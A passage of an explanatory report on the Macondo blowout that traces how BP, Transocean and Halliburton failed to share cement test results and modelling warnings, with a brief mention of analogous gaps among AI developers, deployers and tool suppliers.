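# Information silos among BP, Transocean and Halliburton before the Macondo blowout, and their lessons for AI supply chains

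## Who did what at Macondo, and who depended on whose information?

Macondo was an exploratory oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, about 50 miles off Louisiana, in roughly 5,000 feet of water. On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose out of the well, reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. Three companies did most of the work. BP, the operator, held the lease, designed the well and directed the job. Transocean, the drilling contractor, owned and crewed the rig. Halliburton, a service company, designed and pumped the cement that was supposed to seal the bottom of the well.

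The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written by lawyers for the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, concluded that all three companies had failed to pass key information to people who could have made a difference. Safety information is in a silo when one organisation or group holds it but the people who must make decisions based on it do not receive or understand it. AI products can have the same weakness, since the company that trains a model, the company that deploys it and the suppliers of the tools it uses may each know only part of the risk. It is less clear how far silos explain the Macondo blowout, because some of the most important warnings appeared on gauges in front of the people in charge.

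### What keeps a deepwater well closed

Oil and gas collect in porous rock beneath a layer they cannot pass through. The weight of everything above squeezes them, and engineers call the pressure of the fluid inside the rock the pore pressure. Drilling into this rock opens a path to the surface, so the crew needs barriers. A barrier is anything that keeps oil and gas from flowing up the well, such as heavy mud, cement or a valve.

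During drilling, the main barrier is mud, a dense blend of fluids and additives. The crew pumps it down the drill pipe and out through the bit, and it carries crushed rock back up the annulus, the gap around the pipe. The column of mud also presses on the rock. If the pressure is too low, oil, gas or water enters the well. This is called a kick, and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. If the pressure is too high, the mud cracks the rock and drains into it, which lowers the column and can also cause a kick.

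Drillers measure density in pounds per gallon (ppg) and pressure in pounds per square inch (psi). The pressure at the foot of a still column of fluid is:

psi = 0.052 × ppg × feet

Here "feet" means vertical height. The constant only converts units. A column one inch square and one foot tall holds 12 cubic inches, a gallon holds 231, and 12 divided by 231 is 0.052. So 10,000 feet of 14 ppg mud exerts 0.052 × 14 × 10,000 = 7,280 psi, while the same height of 8.6 ppg seawater exerts 4,472 psi.

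Deeper rock usually needs heavier mud, and at some depth mud heavy enough to hold back the fluids at the bottom of the hole would crack the weaker rock higher up. The crew then stops, lines the hole with steel pipe called casing, and cements it in place. Each new casing has to fit through the last one, so a well allows only a limited number of these steps. BP had planned to drill Macondo to 19,650 feet but stopped at 18,360, with little room left between mud that was too light and mud that was too heavy. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, the mud weight needed to hold back a layer of salt water near the bottom and the weight that would fracture the reservoir differed by 0.2 pounds per gallon (ppg). At 18,000 feet, that is a difference of less than 190 psi in a mud column exerting more than 13,000 psi.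 The Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) explains that drillers normally like to stay at least 0.5 ppg below the fracture point.

To cement the last casing, the cementers pump liquid cement, or slurry, down the inside of the pipe and out through its open end. Most of the slurry rises into the annulus around the casing, and a little stays in the lowest stretch of casing, the shoe track. Once hard, the cement should block both the outside and the inside of the pipe. Because wet slurry also presses on fragile rock, the Macondo team used foamed cement, which contains fine nitrogen bubbles that make it lighter. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves more than five storeys tall, stood above the well on the seabed. Its rams, the steel blocks that close off the well, need 40 seconds to a minute to shut, and they cannot stop gas that has already passed them into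 the riser, the mile-long pipe up to the rig.

Temporary abandonment means securing a drilled well so that the rig can leave and another rig can complete the well later. The crew has to remove the riser and the blowout preventer, so they first replace the mud in the riser with seawater. BP's plan called for replacing mud with seawater well below the seabed, down to 8,367 feet, before setting a second cement plug near the top of the well.

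The formula gives a rough estimate of that swap's effect. With 14.1 ppg mud all the way up, the pressure at 18,000 feet is about 13,200 psi. The oil and gas layers at that depth had pore pressures equivalent to 12.6 to 13.1 ppg, or roughly 11,800 to 12,260 psi, so the mud held them with more than 900 psi to spare. Replacing the top 8,367 feet of mud with seawater lowers the pressure by about 2,400 psi, leaving it 1,000 to 1,450 psi below the pore pressures. This estimate treats the fluids as still and ignores the spacer, which the crew pumps between the mud and seawater to keep them apart. After the swap, the well depended on the cement at the bottom, and the blowout preventer could help only if somebody noticed a kick in time.

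### From February to 20 April 2010

The Deepwater Horizon resumed drilling the well in early February, replacing another Transocean rig, the Marianas, which a hurricane had damaged. In March and April the crew dealt with kicks and losses of mud, including a loss on 4 April at about 18,260 feet. Drilling stopped on 9 April, and about five days of measurements showed enough oil and gas to make the well worth keeping. BP's engineers then went through several versions of the abandonment plan in little more than a week. On 19 April Halliburton pumped the final cement. On 20 April the rig's leaders accepted a pressure test result that should have stopped the job, and the crew went on replacing mud with seawater. At about 8.50 in the evening the fluid in the well became too light to hold back the reservoir. The first odd readings came at 9.01, mud reached the rig floor at about 9.40, and the explosions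 followed at about 9.49.

### Seven BP employees among 126 people

BP was in charge of Macondo, but it employed only seven of the 126 people on the rig on the day of the blowout. Transocean employed 79, and eleven other companies employed the rest.

BP's engineers worked in Houston, where Brian Morel and Mark Hafle designed the well and planned its casing under Gregg Walz, who had led the engineering team only since March. John Guide, the wells team leader, was responsible for operations and supervised BP's well site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig. Within BP, information about the design and information about the work therefore went up separate reporting lines. The company was also reorganising, and many of the managers over the Macondo team had been in their posts for only a few months. The well site leaders on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, worked alternating 12-hour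 shifts. Kaluza was filling in for Ronnie Sepulvado, who had worked on the Deepwater Horizon since 2001 and had left for a training course.

Transocean's crew did the drilling. Its toolpushers managed day-to-day drilling and supervised the drillers, who ran the machinery and watched the well from a small cabin on the drill floor. On the evening of the blowout, Jason Anderson was the toolpusher on duty and Dewey Revette was the driller.

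Halliburton's lead cementing specialist, Jesse Gagliano, worked in BP's building, near its engineers, while other Halliburton staff went offshore to pump the cement. Sperry Drilling, a Halliburton subsidiary, supplied two mudloggers, Joseph Keith and Cathleenia Willis, whose job was to collect data from the rig's sensors and watch it for kicks. M-I SWACO, part of the oilfield company Schlumberger, provided the mud and the spacer and had five mud engineers aboard.

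Because of this division of tasks, each group could directly observe one part of the well and relied on others for information about the rest.

| Group | Knew first-hand | Had to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| BP's engineers in Houston | The design, the pressure estimates, the reasons for each change of plan | Halliburton's laboratory results; what people on the rig saw and how they read it |
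| BP's well site leaders | Operations and tests on the rig as they happened | Late changes from Houston and the reasons for them; how the cement had done in the laboratory |
| Transocean's toolpushers and drillers | Pumps, valves, pressures and flow at the drill floor | BP's procedure for each step; how doubtful the cement job was |
| Halliburton's cementers | The slurry recipe, the laboratory tests, the pumping | The shape and pressures of the hole; what BP's abandonment plan would later ask of the cement |
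| Sperry's mudloggers | Live readings of pressure, fluid volume and gas | Which pumps and tanks the crew was using, and so which readings were normal |
| M-I SWACO's mud engineers | The density, make-up and stock of mud and spacer | How deep BP wanted the seawater to go, and which tests it would run on the way |

Raw data was not enough for the mudloggers. A rising volume in the mud tanks is a classic sign of a kick, but the volume in a tank also rises when the crew moves fluid into it from another. A mudlogger who doesn't know about the transfer cannot tell the two apart from the volume alone.

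The companies also had ways to share information. Reports on the rig's operations went out to about 80 BP employees and contractors, and Gagliano could walk to the desks of the people who needed his test results. The contract was fairly clear too. BP kept control of the casing, the mud and the completion work, as the Chemical Safety Board describes it, while Transocean agreed to maintain the well control equipment and to use all reasonable means to prevent blowouts. But the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council observed that splitting technical expertise among so many contractors impaired the industry's ability to keep an overall view of a complex well's safety margins. BP was best placed to form that view, though it had to get several pieces of the information from its contractors.

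### The investigations and what they could not see

Nearly everything known about these exchanges comes from inquiries held after the blowout. Anderson, Revette and both assistant drillers on duty died, along with five other Transocean workers and two M-I SWACO mud engineers, so no inquiry could ask them how they had read the well that evening. The rig's own data recorders lie on the seabed, and the physical evidence of the oil's full path is more than two miles beneath it.

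BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) was the first to come out. BP had an internal team write it when the company already faced enormous claims. The team had partial live data from the rig, little physical evidence and restricted access to witnesses, and it made no verbatim record of its interviews. The report was published on 8 September 2010, three days after BP had lifted the blowout preventer off the well, so the team could not use the later forensic examination.

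Transocean had the opposite interest, and its investigation reached a conclusion that suited it. Ambrose (2011), one of the company's managing directors, told Congress that he had led the investigation (*Oversight Hearing on the BOEMRE/U.S. Coast Guard Joint Investigation Team Report*). His team attributed the disaster to a chain of interrelated decisions, many of them BP's, according to Offshore Engineer's *Transocean's Macondo report pins blame on BP*. Transocean also said it had properly maintained the blowout preventer (Dittrick, 2011, *Transocean's Macondo report blames BP for oil spill*), but the commission's lawyers had already found that the company had not followed the manufacturer's maintenance recommendations.

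That commission, which President Obama created in May 2010, had no financial stake in the answer. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill published its *Final Report* in January 2011, and its Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit, published a fuller technical account in February. Bartlit's team questioned the companies in public and had Chevron test cement made from materials that Halliburton supplied. But Congress never gave the commission the power to compel evidence. Bartlit thought this did not meaningfully hinder him, since all but a few companies and individuals cooperated, though he still relied on what they chose to hand over. He too finished before the examination of the blowout preventer was complete.

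The U.S. Coast Guard and the offshore regulator, BOEMRE, ran a joint inquiry with formal powers and public hearings. The Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* covers the rig, the fire and the evacuation. A second volume, published by BOEMRE in September 2011, covers the well. BOEMRE's position was awkward because it was the renamed Minerals Management Service, which had approved BP's plans for Macondo, including the unusually deep upper plug.

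At the request of the Secretary of the Interior, a 15-member National Academies committee of experts investigated the causes of the blowout and published its final report in 2012. It did not assign responsibility to particular companies or people. Litigation limited what the committee could learn from the industry. Cameron, which made the blowout preventer, declined to give a presentation on the device, and court orders kept the committee from seeing the results of a later round of tests.

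The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, was the last to report, in volumes published from 2014 to 2016. It could build on the earlier inquiries and paid more attention than most to how people worked together. Its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) treats the mudlogger's role as a case study and examines the gap between the work BP planned and the work Transocean's crew carried out.

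A federal court heard the civil claims and ruled on fault in 2014. It could compel evidence and test it through cross-examination, but its task was to decide liability among parties who each had good reason to blame the others.

These interests do show in the findings. BP's and Transocean's investigators, who disagreed about much else, both concluded that the oil and gas came up inside the casing through the shoe track, and therefore through Halliburton's cement. Halliburton's representatives preferred a route up the outside, past a seal at the wellhead. When the crew of a later rig opened the casing in October 2010, they found fluid in the annulus outside it at 13.0 to 14.3 ppg, close to the density of the mud left there before the blowout. Oil and gas flowing that way would have flushed the mud out. The physical evidence favours BP and Transocean, and the National Commission's Chief Counsel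 agreed with them on the route, but there is no comparable physical evidence of what people on the rig told each other.

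## What did Halliburton's cement tests show, and which results reached BP?

The oil and gas very probably came up through Halliburton's cement. Before the job, Halliburton ran four foam stability tests on versions of the Macondo slurry to check whether the foamed cement would keep its bubbles and its design density as it set. Three samples clearly failed and the fourth gave a borderline result. When Halliburton started pumping, BP had only one of the results, a failure, and there is no sign that anyone at either company had treated it as a reason to change the recipe.

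### Why BP and Halliburton chose foam

Foamed cement begins as an ordinary liquid cement called the base slurry. On the rig, cementers inject nitrogen into it along with a surfactant, a soap-like additive that helps bubbles form and last. They can adjust the cement's weight during the job by changing the nitrogen flow.

At Macondo the companies planned to lighten a 16.7 ppg base slurry to 14.5 ppg. This reduces the pressure on the rock by about 114 psi for every 1,000 feet of cement, which was useful because the well had such a narrow pressure margin.

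According to lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, BP's Brian Morel seems to have been the first to suggest foamed cement for the final casing. His reason was the cement's strength over the life of the well. Halliburton's Jesse Gagliano agreed. The case for foam grew stronger after the well lost mud in early April, because both companies calculated that lighter cement was less likely to crack the rock.

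Operators commonly use foamed cement on the first, shallow casings of a deepwater well, but less often on the deepest casing or in a hole full of oil-based mud. BP had little experience using it there. Oil breaks down most foaming surfactants, as a BP cementing expert warned Morel on 8 March.

The plan used both foamed and plain cement. The foamed slurry went down the casing first and up into the annulus around it. A plain "tail" slurry followed, which should have ended up in the shoe track inside the casing, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council. To flow up the inside of the casing, oil had to get past the foamed cement and then the plain cement.

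### How foam fails, and how a laboratory tests it

Stable foam hardens into cement full of tiny, separate bubbles. In unstable foam, the bubbles merge into larger ones, and the hardened cement may let oil and gas through. If the foam is very unstable, nitrogen breaks out of the cement altogether. Nobody has established exactly what unstable foam does at the bottom of a well, but technical authorities agree that cementers should pump only stable designs.

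To test a design, a technician whips base slurry in a sealed blender with air, which stands in for nitrogen. The technician measures out enough slurry to give the design density if the foam fills the blender's fixed volume. If the foam doesn't expand that far, it is too heavy from the start.

In one version of the test, the wet foam stands in a measuring cylinder for two hours and the technician looks for large bubbles and other signs of separation. Halliburton used another version, in which the foam sets in a closed tube and the technician then removes the cement and measures its density at different heights. If the densities differ, bubbles have risen or solids have sunk. A sample with equal densities can still fail if it is well above the design density, because either gas has escaped or the laboratory never got enough gas into the slurry.

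The American Petroleum Institute (API), which publishes the industry's recommended procedures, lists five signs of unstable foam:

- more than a trace of free liquid
- large bubbles on top of the sample
- an excessive gap at the top of the specimen
- streaks, or a change from light to dark, from top to bottom
- large variations in density from top to bottom

API does not quantify any of these, so two competent people can disagree about a borderline sample. Its procedure for foam also omits conditioning, which is stirring the base slurry, usually while heating it, before adding the gas. Each laboratory could therefore choose how long to stir, which affected the results.

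The densities are easier to interpret as gas content. At laboratory pressure the air in the foam weighs almost nothing, so:

gas share of volume = 1 − (foam density ÷ base slurry density)

The base slurry weighs 16.7 ppg, so foam at the 14.5 ppg target is about 13% gas (1 − 14.5 ÷ 16.7). The share falls to 10% at 15.0 ppg and 5% at 15.9 ppg. By this measure, a sample at 17.6 ppg has no gas left. Losing gas cannot raise the cement's density above 16.7 ppg, so in that sample solids must also have settled or water must have separated out.

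### Four tests before the job

The figures below come from the Chief Counsel's team, except for the gas shares, which follow from the formula.

| Test, 2010 | Retarder (gallons per sack) | Conditioning | Top / bottom density (target 14.5 ppg) | Gas left (target 13%) | Verdict | Ready before the job? | With BP before the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 February | 0.20 | None | 16.8 / 17.6 | None | Unstable | Yes | No |
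| About 17 February | 0.20 | 2 hours, reported to BP as none | 15.9 / 15.9 | 5% | Unstable | Yes | Yes |
| About 13 April | 0.08 | 1.5 hours | 15.7 / 15.1 | 6% / 10% | Unstable | Yes | No |
| About 18 April | 0.08 or 0.09 | 3 hours | 15.0 / 15.0 | 10% | Arguable | Uncertain | No |

The Deepwater Horizon had arrived at Macondo carrying dry cement blend that Halliburton had designed for another BP well, Kodiak #2. On 10 February Gagliano asked Halliburton's laboratory in Broussard, Louisiana, to try a pilot recipe using this blend. The pilot recipe contained about twice as much retarder, the additive that delays setting, as the slurry Halliburton eventually pumped, and correspondingly less water. The recipes were otherwise the same, and both included a defoamer, an additive that suppresses bubbles. Its inclusion surprised BP's in-house cementing expert when he reviewed the design after the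 blowout.

Both February samples failed badly. The 13 February sample was denser than the base slurry from top to bottom. The 17 February sample was even throughout but lacked about two-thirds of the intended gas. The laboratory also found that the base slurry had a very low yield point, meaning it took little force to make it flow. A very low yield point can indicate that the slurry, and any foam made from it, will be unstable.

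On 8 March, Gagliano emailed BP about cementing one of the Macondo casings and attached a laboratory report. The report included the 17 February result but not the worse one from 13 February, and it wrongly stated that the laboratory had not conditioned the slurry. On 1 April, Morel asked Halliburton to start testing for the final casing and wrote that BP needed the data "well in advance". Gagliano replied the same day and attached the same report.

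BP therefore had a failed foam test on file for six weeks, but the failure was easy to miss. The top and bottom figures matched, and Halliburton listed them as specific gravity, which is density relative to water. To spot the failure, a BP engineer had to convert a figure of about 1.91 into 15.9 ppg and know to compare it with the 14.5 ppg target. The Chief Counsel found no indication that Halliburton had pointed out what the figures meant, or that anyone at BP had asked.

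Halliburton apparently did no more testing until 12 April, when Gagliano ordered tests with cement, additives and water from the rig. The foam test ran from about 13 April to about 15 April. Both ends of this sample were too heavy, and the top was heavier than the bottom.

On 17 April Gagliano emailed BP two more laboratory reports, covering retarder doses of 0.08 and 0.09 gallons per sack. Neither report included a foam test. In the email he discussed thickening time (how long the slurry stays liquid enough to pump), presumably because the dose would affect it. Halliburton never sent BP the 13 April result.

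Halliburton's laboratory ran the test again on about 18 April and doubled the conditioning time to three hours, apparently because somebody at the company had noticed the problem. The Chief Counsel's team suggested that the staff may have hoped for a better result. Halliburton said that its laboratory derived conditioning times from pumping times. Industry experts objected that rig crews do not usually stir the base slurry before adding nitrogen, so hours of warm stirring make a sample look better than the cement in the well will be.

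Halliburton gave BP only the milder of the two February foam results and neither of the April ones. The results may also not have reached the right people inside Halliburton. The Chief Counsel's team could not tell whether the people responsible for the design were unaware of the results, did not understand their importance, or knew about them but did not think they were serious enough to act on.

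### Did anyone see the 18 April result in time?

Halliburton's case that the slurry was stable rests on the 18 April test, which may have ended too late to affect the job. Handwritten notes suggest that the test began at 2.15 a.m. on 18 April, a little over 46 hours before the crew finished pumping the cement at 12.35 a.m. on 20 April. If the sample needed 48 hours, the result came after pumping had finished.

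In Oil & Gas Journal's *Halliburton officials defend Macondo well's cement job*, a Halliburton official named Roth described a foam sample that had cured in a water bath for 48 hours and showed "good stability". But Halliburton later complained that the commission was wrong to assume the test took 48 hours. In a statement carried by gCaptain, it said the test takes only as long as the cement needs to set, which may be less.

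Eight months after the blowout, Halliburton's lawyers produced a record from the company's computer system. They said it showed that Gagliano was sent an email notice at about 4.14 p.m. on 19 April that all tests for the job were "finished in lab". This was 38 hours after the test began and more than three hours before the cement job.

Even if the record is accurate, it does not show that Gagliano opened the email or looked at the densities, and Halliburton avoided claiming that any engineer had. The company argued that its system would not have sent a "finished" notice for a failed test, but it did not disclose what counted as a pass or who had decided that this test met the standard. The Chief Counsel's team concluded that Halliburton had not fully reviewed the result before pumping the cement. BP received the result on 26 April, six days after the blowout.

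The result was ambiguous anyway. The laboratory may have made foam at 14.5 ppg and lost a little gas as the sample set. Half a pound per gallon isn't clearly a "large" change by API's criteria, so Halliburton could then call the slurry stable. Or the laboratory may have failed to get the foam any lighter than 15.0 ppg. In that case API advises redesigning the slurry, because a field crew will also find it difficult to reach the right density. Halliburton's documents don't show which happened.

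It is also unclear which recipe the laboratory tested. The slurry pumped into the well contained 0.09 gallons of retarder per sack. The Chief Counsel's team reported the dose in the 18 April test as 0.08 in its main text but 0.09 in its summary table. If 0.09 is correct, Halliburton tested the pumped recipe once, with a borderline result. If 0.08 is correct, nobody tested the foam stability of the pumped recipe before the job.

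The evidence leans towards 0.08. Both April tests have the same identification number in the summary table, which is consistent with a repeat of the same recipe. Halliburton also said in October 2010 that it had not run a foam stability test on the final mixture.

### Halliburton's replies

Halliburton made this admission as part of a wider defence, in a public statement responding to the commission's release of test results from Chevron and a letter about Halliburton's own tests. The commission released both on 28 October 2010.

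Halliburton said that the February tests used a different slurry, and Halliburton (2011) added that they were pilot tests, run before anyone knew the final conditions in the well. This defence is partly fair, since extra retarder can thin a slurry and make it less stable, so the February figures may exaggerate how bad the final recipe was. But the slurry tested in February was the current design at the time, and it had failed under the conditions that BP then expected. Halliburton had good reason to change the recipe and tell BP, even if the details of the well later changed.

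Halliburton called the 13 April test irrelevant, saying the laboratory had used the wrong amount of cement blend. It also said BP knew about the problems with the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tests warned of cement problems before well's blowout*. The commission's Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit, had acknowledged in his letter that the test might have gone wrong. His team and an independent expert later studied the laboratory document that Halliburton cited, but could not confirm the error from it alone. They also reported that Gagliano had not alerted BP to the result.

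If the laboratory did botch the 13 April test, Halliburton had no valid foam test of its April recipe on 15 April, four days before the cement job. Its only other results at that point were the two February failures. The company could have told BP at once that it still lacked a passing result.

Halliburton also said that BP had changed the mixture after Halliburton tested it. Marketplace's *Halliburton gets heat for failure to test cement* (2010) reported that Halliburton said it had run some tests on BP's new mixture, but not a foam stability test. The two companies had discussed using more retarder because they planned to pump slowly and needed the cement to stay liquid for longer. On 17 April Morel told Gagliano that he preferred the extra pumping time.

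BP therefore shares responsibility for the late change. But in this reply Halliburton also concedes that it pumped a foamed slurry without testing the stability of that exact recipe. Morel stated his preference on 17 April, and the final foam test seems to have begun at 2.15 the next morning, so the laboratory could in principle have used the higher dose.

Halliburton's staff did not consistently defend the slurry. Richard Vargo, one of its cementing experts, told the commission in November 2010, "I don't think at this point I would choose to run this slurry."

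### Tests after the blowout

Outside laboratories then tried to find out whether the slurry had been stable. The cement left on the Deepwater Horizon had sunk with the rig, so the laboratories mostly tested substitutes.

BP hired CSI Laboratories, a cement consultancy, for its internal investigation. Halliburton would not supply its proprietary additives, so CSI made a model slurry with other companies' products. The foam was unstable under several test conditions, and BP's team concluded that nitrogen had probably broken out of the cement in the well. These tests are the weakest of the later evidence because CSI used different additives and because BP, which had an interest in blaming the cement, paid for the work.

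Chevron's tests for the commission used cement closer to the original. Halliburton supplied the same kinds of cement and additives it had used at Macondo, but from different batches. Oil & Gas Journal's *Tests suggest Macondo cement was unstable, commission told* reported that a federal court order to preserve evidence kept the commission from testing the rig's own materials.

*Cement Testing Results* (Gardner, 2010) describes nine foam tests at Chevron's laboratory in Houston. Halliburton had not disclosed its full test method, so Chevron tried several, with conditioning times from zero to three hours. None of the tests produced a stable foam. In the three tests that used Halliburton's cement and three hours of conditioning, the foam left the blender at about 14.7 ppg. After two hours in a measuring cylinder, samples of the foam ranged from 15.0 to 16.5 ppg.

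Chevron also tried cement straight from the manufacturer instead of Halliburton's sample, but the foam was no better. It set at about 14 ppg at the top and more than 19 ppg near the bottom. In a separate test, two-inch cubes of the foamed slurry lost about a quarter of their height in 48 hours. The laboratory had planned to study how contamination with drilling mud and spacer affected the foam, but dropped those tests because it could not make a stable foam.

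Many of Chevron's other measurements, including thickening time, were reasonably close to Halliburton's, which makes it less likely that Chevron mixed the slurry badly. Chevron also saw solids settling out of the base slurry in six of the nine tests. If solids also settled in the well, they could have damaged the plain cement in the shoe track as well as the foam outside it.

Halliburton disputed Chevron's methods, which did differ from its own. Chevron conditioned its three-hour samples at 135°F and Halliburton conditioned its April samples at 180°F, so Chevron never exactly repeated the one test that Halliburton regarded as a pass. Some of Chevron's samples also failed differently. In its three-hour runs, the cement that set hard was mostly lighter than the target, whereas all of Halliburton's set samples were heavier.

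The joint inquiry by the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator commissioned further tests. Oilfield Testing & Consulting's *JIT Macondo Well Testing* (2011) reports results for both retarder doses, from tests that used new materials and one sample of Macondo cement supplied by the Coast Guard. Bubbles broke out of every foam sample. At both doses, uncontaminated foam also settled and released free liquid after 1.5 hours of conditioning, but not after three hours. This supports the experts who thought Halliburton's long conditioning on 18 April had made a pass more likely.

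The results also bear on the two doubts about that test. With 0.09 gallons of retarder and three hours of conditioning, the foam never expanded enough to fill the blender. It weighed 15.2 ppg both at the start and two hours later, close to Halliburton's 15.0. With 0.08 gallons, it started at 14.7 ppg. It is therefore plausible, especially at the higher dose, that Halliburton's laboratory never got the foam down to 14.5 ppg.

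The change in dose affected pumping. On the faster of two heating schedules, slurry with 0.08 gallons thickened to a given stiffness in about six hours, while slurry with 0.09 took more than eight. But neither dose gave a stable foam, so knowing which one Halliburton tested on 18 April is more useful for judging the company's checks than for explaining how the cement behaved.

Oilfield Testing & Consulting's density measurements slightly favor Halliburton. The plain slurry measured 16.9 ppg wet and averaged 17.2 to 17.4 ppg once set. If foamed cement gains similar density as it hardens, the half-pound excess on 18 April could have occurred without much gas escaping. The gas shares calculated earlier are therefore estimates, and this uncertainty affects the 18 April estimate most.

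The sample of actual Macondo cement foamed only to 15.6 ppg and had not set hard after 48 hours. A fresh sample would have been the best evidence available, but this blend was more than a year old when it was tested, and industry experts had already told the Chief Counsel's team that the blend left over from Halliburton's April tests had probably degraded.

All these laboratories made their foam at atmospheric pressure, while the pressure at the bottom of the well was about 13,000 psi. Nitrogen shrinks under pressure, so the cementers had to start with far more of it by volume. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council estimated the foam's density at the surface at about 6 ppg, which by the same formula makes it almost two-thirds gas. No test reproduced the foam's descent to the bottom of the well, and the committee concluded that the results could not represent the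 foam during pumping or once in place.

The committee also described how the cement could have failed even if the foam had been stable. The 16.7 ppg tail slurry sat on top of the 6 ppg foam near the surface, and a heavy liquid above a light one tends to sink. The tail slurry probably fell into the foam and perhaps through it. Foamed cement would then have ended up in the shoe track, where it would probably have been weaker than the plain cement in BP's plan.

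The Chief Counsel's team counted 12 clear failures, three at Halliburton and nine at Chevron, and one arguable pass. It judged from this evidence that the slurry was very likely unstable. The joint inquiry was more cautious and did not pinpoint what had caused the cement to fail, as McCulley noted in *Macondo report draws mixed response* when the final report came out.

By 15 April, Halliburton had three laboratory test results for the foam, all failures. These tests were the available check on the foam, so Halliburton should have told BP about the failures before BP decided whether to pump, despite the doubts about conditions at the bottom of the well.

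## Why did the cement warnings that BP did have change nothing?

Halliburton kept most of its foam test results to itself, but it sent BP one explicit warning about the cement. At about 9 p.m. on 18 April, the evening before the job, Jesse Gagliano emailed BP's engineers the latest pumping procedure, along with a report that rated the well as having a severe gas flow problem. BP went ahead without changing the plan. The warning was hard to find in the report, and it concerned a decision that BP had made two days earlier.

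### Centralizers and the OptiCem model

The long steel pipe that lines a well, called the casing, rarely hangs exactly in the middle of the hole. Where it leans to one side, cement rising outside it flows more easily up the wide side of the gap and leaves mud behind in the narrow side. Oil and gas can later flow through this channel of mud. Centralizers fit around the casing and hold it away from the wall. Engineers measure how well centred the casing is by its standoff, which is the narrowest gap as a percentage of the gap around a perfectly centred pipe. Near the bottom of Macondo, the hole was about 9 inches wide and the casing 7, so 70% standoff meant a gap of 0.7 inches on one side and 1.3 on the other.

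OptiCem, Halliburton's cementing simulator, used the shape of the hole, the centralizer positions, the fluids and the pump rates to calculate where each fluid would end up. It also calculated the equivalent circulating density (ECD), which is the pressure of the moving fluid on the rock, expressed as a mud weight. Its gas flow potential score rated how easily gas could enter the cement as it set. Channels of mud left in the annulus raise the ECD because they take up room, so the cement rises higher and the taller column presses harder on the rock below.

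Gagliano's main runs gave very different answers:

| Run | Centralizers assumed | Prediction | What BP did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | No layout; 70% standoff assumed | No significant channels | Chose a single long string of casing |
| 15 April, afternoon | 10 | Channels; "moderate" gas flow problem | Morel replied that it was too late to get more |
| 15 April, evening | 21 | Fewer channels; "minor" gas flow problem | Flew 15 more to the rig, then left them off |
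| 18 April | 7 | Channels; "severe" gas flow problem | Kept to six |

### Fifteen centralizers fly out and stay in their boxes

BP's January plan for the well called for at least 11 centralizers, though for a deeper hole and wider casing. On 31 March Brian Morel asked the supplier, Weatherford, for seven to ten. Weatherford had six in stock and needed up to ten days to make more. Lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling said that was soon enough, but that Morel did not order them.

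The favourable run of 14 April assumed good centring and a hole of ideal shape, because BP did not yet have measurements of the real hole. When Gagliano added the measurements the next day, the model showed that six centralizers would not prevent channels. He told Gregg Walz and Brett Cocales, a BP operations engineer, that afternoon. John Guide was away, so Walz got approval for more centralizers from Guide's superior, David Sims. Cocales then ordered another 15, as many as one helicopter could carry.

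BP's engineers were mainly worried about equivalent circulating density (ECD). After the well lost drilling mud in early April, they feared it would lose cement too. The Chief Counsel's Report found that they do not seem to have been directly concerned about whether channels in the cement would stop it from sealing off the oil and gas.

Gagliano also emailed the results for ten centralizers. They put standoff at 77 to 91% along the lowest 200 feet of casing, but at only 14% near 17,811 feet, close to the highest layer where BP expected oil or gas. Morel (2010), who was on the rig and did not know about the helicopter, replied in *RE: OptiCem Report* that it was too late to get more centralizers, and that gravity would hopefully keep the pipe centred in a vertical hole. Cocales corrected him the next day, writing that even in a perfectly straight hole, a pipe does not end up in the centre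 unless something holds it there.

By then BP had dropped the extra centralizers. The six already on the rig were one-piece units, but the extra ones slipped over the casing and needed separate collars to hold them in place. Weatherford's drawings showed this. Cocales had forwarded the drawings to the engineering team on 15 April, but the engineers apparently did not study them. Morel found out on 16 April when he looked at the parts. He told Guide that the collars were coming by boat and would arrive in plenty of time.

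Guide decided against the extra centralizers anyway. BP had recently had trouble with this design, since the collars could come off and a loose centralizer could jam the casing partway down the hole. Fitting the centralizers would also take ten hours. Walz and Sims agreed with him. The danger of jamming was real, but nobody properly weighed it against the danger of channels in the cement. BP did not consult the Weatherford technician who had flown out with the parts, or ask Gagliano to model the six-centralizer layout that Morel had drawn up.

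Cocales wrote to Morel, "who cares, it's done, end of story", in an email that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) later made public. He testified that he was frustrated after days of debate about the model. In the same email, he explained that he would rather have to "squeeze" than get stuck, meaning he preferred the risk of repairing the cement later by pumping more through holes in the casing. Gagliano did not expect anything worse either, and told congressional investigators that he had not thought there would be a well control issue.

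BP did not tell Halliburton what it had decided. Gagliano found out on 17 April from a Halliburton cementer on the rig. The cementer had heard it from a colleague, who had learned it by chance. Gagliano emailed BP to confirm the decision and ask whether he should rerun the model. Nobody replied, but he reran it anyway.

### The warning on page 18

Gagliano created Halliburton's *9 7/8" X 7" Production Casing Design Report* (2010) at 11.25 a.m. on 18 April, about eight hours after the crew had started lowering the casing. The centralizers go on the lowest lengths of pipe, which enter the well first, so adding more by then would have meant pulling casing back out.

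The report has 33 pages and no summary. The gas flow warning is on page 18, between two tables of pumping pressures. It lists a score of 10.29, rates the problem "SEVERE" and assigns the well to "flow condition 3", but it does not explain the scale or give an acceptable score. The channels appear only on page 23, as unexplained jagged lines on a diagram of the well. Halliburton staff later had to explain that the green areas represented channels.

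An experienced reader could also have found the problem in the numbers. Page 19 shows the top of the cement at about 16,140 feet, more than 1,100 feet higher than BP had specified. Halliburton had calculated a volume that would fill the annulus only to BP's level, so the extra height implies that a lot of mud would stay behind. Page 18 also shows the ECD peaking at 14.80 ppg, although BP was trying to stay below 14.5. But a BP engineer had to know both targets and compare them with the reported figures, just as with the foam result that Halliburton had listed as a specific gravity.

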